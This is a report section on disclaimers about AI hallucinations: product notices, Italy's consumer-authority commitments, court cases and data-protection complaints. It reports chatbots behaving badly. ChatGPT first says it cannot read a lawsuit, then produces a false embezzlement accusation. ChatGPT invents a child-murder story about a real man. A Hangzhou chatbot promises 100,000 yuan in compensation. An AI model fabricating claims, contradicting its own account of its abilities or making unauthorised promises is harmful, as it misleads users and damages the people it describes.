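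The Guardian then reported that Google's health overviews advised readers to consult a professional and reminded them that AI can make mistakes, but only in small type at the end of the full answer, which readers had to open. Google replied that the text of many overviews recommends medical attention. MIT Media Lab records Pataranutaporn's warning in the Guardian that people can trust health information too easily when AI disclaimers are missing. Someone who reads only the first lines and closes the page would not see the notice at the end, so its existence is little evidence of how many people Google warned.

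### Google's double-check button

The button that checks Gemini's statements against Google Search has a less direct history. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers pointed out the error, and the value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google said the episode showed the importance of rigorous testing.

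Bard launched the next month with a "Google it" button that suggested related searches. In September 2023 Google turned the button into the colour-coded check, saying this would make answers easier to double-check. Google did not link the feature to the telescope error. The check came seven months after the error, and could have been a response to the embarrassment or work that Google had already planned.

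OpenAI has given a similar reason for connecting ChatGPT to web search. New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* reports that OpenAI executive Nick Turley said GPT-5 still gave wrong answers about 10% of the time and that search helped users verify its answers. ChatGPT already had search when Turley said this, so he was explaining how OpenAI hopes people will use search more than how it decided to add it. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page similarly advised users to treat ChatGPT as "a first draft, not a final source".

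### How much design guidance has to do with it

Little public evidence connects any of these decisions to design research. Apple and Google changed their summaries soon after damaging news stories, and the reasons they gave concerned quality, not how people read warnings. Microsoft's guidelines cite Gemini's notice as an example of good practice, but that doesn't show that Google wrote the notice to follow them. Kelley and colleagues' survey shows that Google studies how people react to notices, but Google published it in 2026, when Gemini already had a notice telling people to double-check.

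A software ticket from January 2026, *Disclaimer* (ngrato), gives a rare view of how one notice began. A contributor to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opened a top-priority task for a notice that the browser's AI assistant can make mistakes, to let users know that the model is not perfect. The contributor had found no design or official wording, so had alerted the design and content teams. In this case, the decision to have a notice came before anyone had settled on a design, though the task's title already contained the industry's usual phrase. One ticket can't show whether OpenAI or Google work the same way.

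### Waiting for better models

Nielsen's advice in February 2025 was to "wait and be happy", based on a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. The trend line fell by three percentage points a year across 72 models with known release dates, and by three points for every tenfold increase in size across 62 models of known size. When extended, both lines reached zero around 2027. Nielsen expected hallucination to become insignificant in most fields by then, but not to disappear, because the last errors are the hardest to remove.

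The two projections support each other less than they seem to, because newer models also tended to be larger. Another problem is that the leaderboard measures how faithful summaries are to their sources, whereas Nielsen defines hallucination as false information. The best model of December 2026 was still wrong about 12% of the time on difficult factual questions.

How long a company must wait also depends on which model it uses. In the 2026 study *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, clinicians found no errors in 24 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, but errors in nine of 24 from DeepSeek-V3.2.

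Others accept the decline but don't find it reassuring. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist, says in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that nobody feels better when told that most of an iceberg is under water. He argues that developers optimise models for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, and that any goal other than truth erodes truth. Klein co-founded an AI company, so he has a stake in the question. TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT* makes a related point about habits, describing a friend who knows that AI makes mistakes but still has it summarise long insurance policies.

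OpenAI's figures for real traffic illustrate the worry that people notice errors less when they are rarer. Major errors appeared in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses and 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. A user who checks ten responses and would recognise any major error has about a 10% chance of finding none with the older model and a 61% chance with the newer one. Most users who checked the newer model this way would therefore see no evidence that they need to check its responses.

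The newer model is still no worse for them, because even if they stopped checking completely, they would accept major errors in 4.8% of responses. A user of GPT-4o would have had to catch more than three quarters of its errors to do as well, and few participants in the experiments on checking came close to that. The comparison changes if people trust a better model with more important questions, because each missed error then does more harm.

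Nielsen's case for waiting is strongest for a product not yet on sale. A complex business application can take two years to build, so a team can reasonably start with a model that isn't good enough and expect a better one by launch. Apple's summaries were already on people's phones, so waiting for a better model meant either leaving the errors in place or switching the feature off.

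## What courts and regulators have made of warnings

Courts and regulators decide whether a warning meets a legal duty, and they can find it adequate without measuring whether anyone reads it. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of what a company may do than of what protects users. The legal weight of a warning depends on the area of law.

| Area of law | What the authority has to decide | What a warning can change |
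|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Whether people had the information they needed to choose and use the product | It can supply some of that information |
| Defamation | Whether a reasonable reader would take a false statement about someone as fact | It can give the reader a reason for doubt |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Whether the company took care and the customer reasonably relied on its statement | It can make reliance less reasonable |
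| Data protection | Whether information about a person is accurate | It leaves the information as it was |

### Italy's three investigations

In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, AGCM, investigated three chatbot providers: DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and ScaleUp, a Turkish company whose NOVA AI service gives access to other companies' chatbots. It suspected each of an unfair commercial practice for telling users too little about hallucinations. AGCM announced in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (30 April 2026) that all three cases had ended with binding commitments and no finding of infringement.

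*AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that consumer law applies even to a free chatbot. Italy's competition authority, AGCM, regards choosing one chatbot over a competitor as a "transactional decision", whether or not the user pays. People who don't know about hallucinations may choose a chatbot believing they can fully rely on it, then make decisions about their health, money or legal affairs on the same assumption.

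DeepSeek's chat window displayed the line "AI-generated, for reference only". AGCM objected that this was generic and appeared in English even when people wrote in Italian. DeepSeek's terms of use mentioned errors and omissions, but users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link, and the terms were also only in English. The homepage, sign-up page and login page had no warning.

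AGCM's opening notice also included an example that fits its definition of hallucination poorly. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), DeepSeek had answered a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 with "Let's talk about something else", which AGCM treated as possible censorship. The reply is evasive but contains no false claim, and a warning about inaccuracies would not tell users that the chatbot avoids a subject. AGCM did not mention the example in its final decision.

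DeepSeek replied that no provider can eliminate hallucinations and that it already reduced them by training on several datasets and retrieving outside information. It also argued that its users were well enough informed, since a second notice appeared inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. That notice was in a more useful place but was worded almost the same as the first.

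AGCM (2025) closed the case on 16 December 2025, after DeepSeek had made four commitments:

- It would show a permanent banner in Italian under the chat box, "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies", with a link to its terms. Similar text would appear on the sign-up page, above the button that creates an account.
- Answers on sensitive subjects, such as law, medicine and finance, would carry a further banner: "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy."
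- It would translate its terms into Italian and show that version by default to users with Italian internet addresses.
- It would try to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training the model further on specialised questions and answers, and giving it current information from authoritative sources.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these measures. AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million if it breaks the commitments, and can suspend its business for up to 30 days if it breaks them repeatedly.

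AGCM considered the permanent banner effective because of its wording, language, visibility and link to the terms. It singled out the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. AGCM cited no evidence of how many people would notice the banner or act on it, and the experiments on general warnings had mixed results.

AGCM also found that the disclosure measures were enough to meet its objection. It welcomed DeepSeek's additional promise to reduce errors, but the decision sets no target, so it would be hard to show that DeepSeek had broken that promise.

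AGCM reasoned that people need to know about hallucinations to choose between chatbots. A warning that would be equally true of every chatbot does not help them much with that choice. They would need comparable error rates, which AGCM did not require any company to publish.

### Mistral and NOVA AI

Mistral argued that AI hallucination is common knowledge. It had a help page on the subject, showed a link to its terms on first use, and said its chatbot, Le Chat, generally advised users to check answers where necessary. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began actively offering Le Chat in Italy through a partnership with a telephone company.

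AGCM (2026) closed the case on 17 February 2026 without ruling on these arguments. The US survey results give some support to the claim about common knowledge, but people can know that AI can be wrong and still trust the answer on the screen.

The notices that AGCM accepted from Mistral are shorter than DeepSeek's.

| Service | Information before the commitments | Accepted notice in the chat window, in translation |
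|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated, for reference only", in English | "AI-generated content. Always verify the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" |
| Le Chat, website | A help page, the terms and advice in some answers | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Find out more" |
| Le Chat, app | The same | "Possible errors in the answers. Find out more" |

AGCM approved both of Mistral's notices because, it said, they clearly invited users to verify the answers. But the app version contains no such invitation, because Mistral left out "Check the answers" when it shortened the notice to fit a small screen. App users see that advice only if they follow the link to the terms. The website version is nearly the same as the ChatGPT notice that Nielsen Norman Group considers weak, so a notice can satisfy a consumer authority and still fall short of what designers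 recommend.

Mistral also put links to its terms in the menu, on the sign-up and login pages, and in the app stores. It expanded the terms, which now warn against treating output as the only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It promised to translate its whole website within four months.

NOVA AI had no warning about hallucinations. AGCM noted that users could have inferred the risk from the notices of the chatbots NOVA AI gave access to, but did not explain what followed from this. It also objected that ScaleUp was unclear about which chatbots users would get. ScaleUp agreed to add warnings and to make clear that NOVA AI is a single interface to several chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. This matters for accuracy because someone who thought the service combined several models might assume that the models corrected one another's mistakes.

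AGCM never decided whether the old notices had broken the law, because all three cases ended in commitments. The decisions also don't directly bind other companies, as GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, points out in its account of the DeepSeek case. But they do offer other companies a fairly clear model: a permanent notice in the user's language that mentions errors and links to a fuller explanation.

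### The Walters defamation case

OpenAI's warnings helped it defend itself in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun issues, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarised passages that Riehl pasted into the chat. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.

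After more attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary anyway, in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement, and Walters was not a party to it. Riehl had a copy of the complaint and knew within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 the court ruled against him on three separate grounds:

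- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts".
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no damage. He could not claim punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

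On the first ground, the court relied on two kinds of warning. OpenAI's terms and other notices warned generally that ChatGPT can be wrong. ChatGPT had also given Riehl what were in effect targeted warnings about this summary, saying that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The ruling therefore doesn't show that a general notice would be enough for a reader with no other reason for doubt.

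The targeted warnings were less clear than they appear in hindsight. ChatGPT said it could not read the complaint but then summarised it, so someone without a copy might have concluded that the later attempt had worked. Continuing to decline would have been a more effective safeguard.

The warnings also helped OpenAI on the second ground, because the court treated them and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence of care. OpenAI's expert called those efforts industry-leading, and Walters offered no evidence to the contrary. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to hallucinate. The court replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been.

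In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Goldman (2025) considers the defamation claim against OpenAI so weak that the ruling settles little. He notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing them. He also doubts that industry practice is a neutral standard, since OpenAI largely sets it and smaller companies may struggle to match it. The lack of damage alone was enough to defeat the claim, so OpenAI would have won even if the court had given its warnings no weight.

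AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends the ruling, arguing that it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify what chatbots tell them. A newspaper that printed the accusation without checking would be easier to sue than OpenAI. That is a reasonable incentive for journalists, who have a professional duty to check, but it gives less protection to a person whose neighbour or employer reads a false accusation in private and believes it.

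Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects defences based on warnings to become harder to sustain, because the more people trust chatbots, the more readily they will take an answer as fact despite the notice beneath it. Tedone, who practises in England, adds that a similar claim there might fail for a different reason. English law requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation, which is difficult to show when the only reader did not believe the statement. A court could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether the warning was adequate.

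### The Air Canada refund

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer lost money by relying on a chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets for CA$1,630.36 in total and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

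The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that the airline was not liable for what its chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to "double-check" one part of its site against another.

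The tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded $650.88 for the difference in fares, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

The chatbot's answer in effect cited a page that contradicted the answer. The tribunal's decision is consistent with the experiments in which most participants never opened a link, though the tribunal did not refer to research on sources.

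The case is weaker evidence about warnings. The tribunal did not mention any notice that the chatbot could make mistakes, so it did not decide whether one would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to contract terms that might have limited its liability but never submitted them. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the false answer may have come from an outdated script instead of a language model, in which case it would not have been a hallucination in the usual sense.

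A general notice might be less persuasive on an airline's website than under ChatGPT. If a general-purpose chatbot gets a refund rule wrong, the user can check with the airline. A customer on the airline's site is already in the natural place to check, so a notice reading "Please verify this answer" would have to direct them to a more authoritative source on it.

### The Hangzhou promise

A Chinese court reached the opposite result when a chatbot promised a user compensation. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the chatbot gave the user inaccurate information, then offered 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if the information was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

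The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding offer on its provider's behalf. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*, the court also found that the provider had met its obligations through its user agreement and disclaimers about possible inaccuracies. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that, under this approach, a developer is liable for a hallucination only if the user can show fault and harm.

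| | Walters | Moffatt | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot got wrong | An accusation against a third person | The company's own refund policy | Information for a user, followed by a promise to pay |
| Information that could have raised doubt | General notices and warnings in the conversation | A link to the correct policy | A user agreement and disclaimers |
| What the reader did | Checked and rejected the answer | Bought two tickets | Sued for compensation |
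| Result | Developer won | Airline paid | Provider won |

The companies that had warned their users won, and the one with no recorded warning lost. But the cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the results to the warnings. Moffatt had a measurable loss and had relied on a company's statement about its own prices, while Riehl had lost nothing and had not believed what the chatbot told him. The three courts also applied different laws.

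### False information about people

Data protection law gives companies less room to rely on a warning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate. The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis.

The first complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it in answers to certain prompts. The second was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. *AI hallucinations: ChatGPT created a fake child murderer* (noyb, 2025) reports that ChatGPT described him as a convicted criminal who had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. ChatGPT also gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his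 home town, which made the story more believable.

noyb argues that a company can't avoid its duty of accuracy by adding a small disclaimer. One of its lawyers, Kleanthi Sardeli, compares this to announcing that you do not comply with the law and expecting the law to go away. Holmen's own fear was that someone might read the story and believe it. A notice may make that reader more careful, but it can't guarantee that they will reject the story, and Holmen has no control over whether they read the notice.

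European regulators had already taken a similar view. In May 2024, a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, reported on ChatGPT. It said OpenAI's transparency measures were useful for preventing misunderstandings but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). The report did not decide either complaint.

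This standard also limits what hedging can achieve. If only confident errors counted as hallucinations, "Holmen may have been convicted of murder" would not be one, but it would still be a false and damaging statement about him. A chatbot would avoid the problem by declining to answer or by answering correctly.

noyb wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and wants the regulator to consider a fine. Deletion is harder than it sounds, because an invented story need not exist anywhere as a stored record. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped calling Holmen a murderer, although noyb fears that false information about him remains in the system.

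Neither complaint has yet led to a published decision, so the strongest legal objection to relying on disclaimers remains untested. Both have moved to Ireland's regulator because OpenAI has its European base there. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the first as pending in late 2025, and noyb listed Holmen's as pending in November 2026, 20 months after he filed it.

### What legislation requires

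Article 50 of the EU's AI Act concerns telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, not warning them that the content may be wrong. BDK Advokati concludes that the Act would not have obliged DeepSeek or ScaleUp to tell users about hallucinations. DeepSeek's old notice, for example, used the words "AI-generated", which told users where the text came from but left them to work out what that meant for its accuracy.

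Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may apply to some chatbots. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, which enforces that law in Italy, claimed that it covers DeepSeek and Mistral because they work like AI search engines. AGCM disagreed and tested the claim by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian. Google returned results about a Dalida song with that title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCom has reserved the right to act, so it may still challenge a notice that AGCM has accepted.

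New York's legislature has passed a bill, *S934* (New York State Senate, 2025), that would require anyone who owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system to display a conspicuous notice that its output may be inaccurate. The notice would have to be designed to inform users "consistently", so a sentence in the terms of use would probably not be enough. Entertainment Partners' *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Transparency Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still awaiting the governor's decision on 31 July 2026. It would take effect 90 days after signing.

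According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, the penalty would be up to $1,000 for each user who did not receive the notice, so leaving it out for 10,000 users could cost up to $10 million. The duty covers operators as well as developers, so it could also apply to a shop or an airline that runs a chatbot built on someone else's model.

The large chatbots already have similar notices, so the bill would probably have more effect on smaller services that have none. Their users would at least learn that errors are possible. But a company could comply with a single general warning that never changes.
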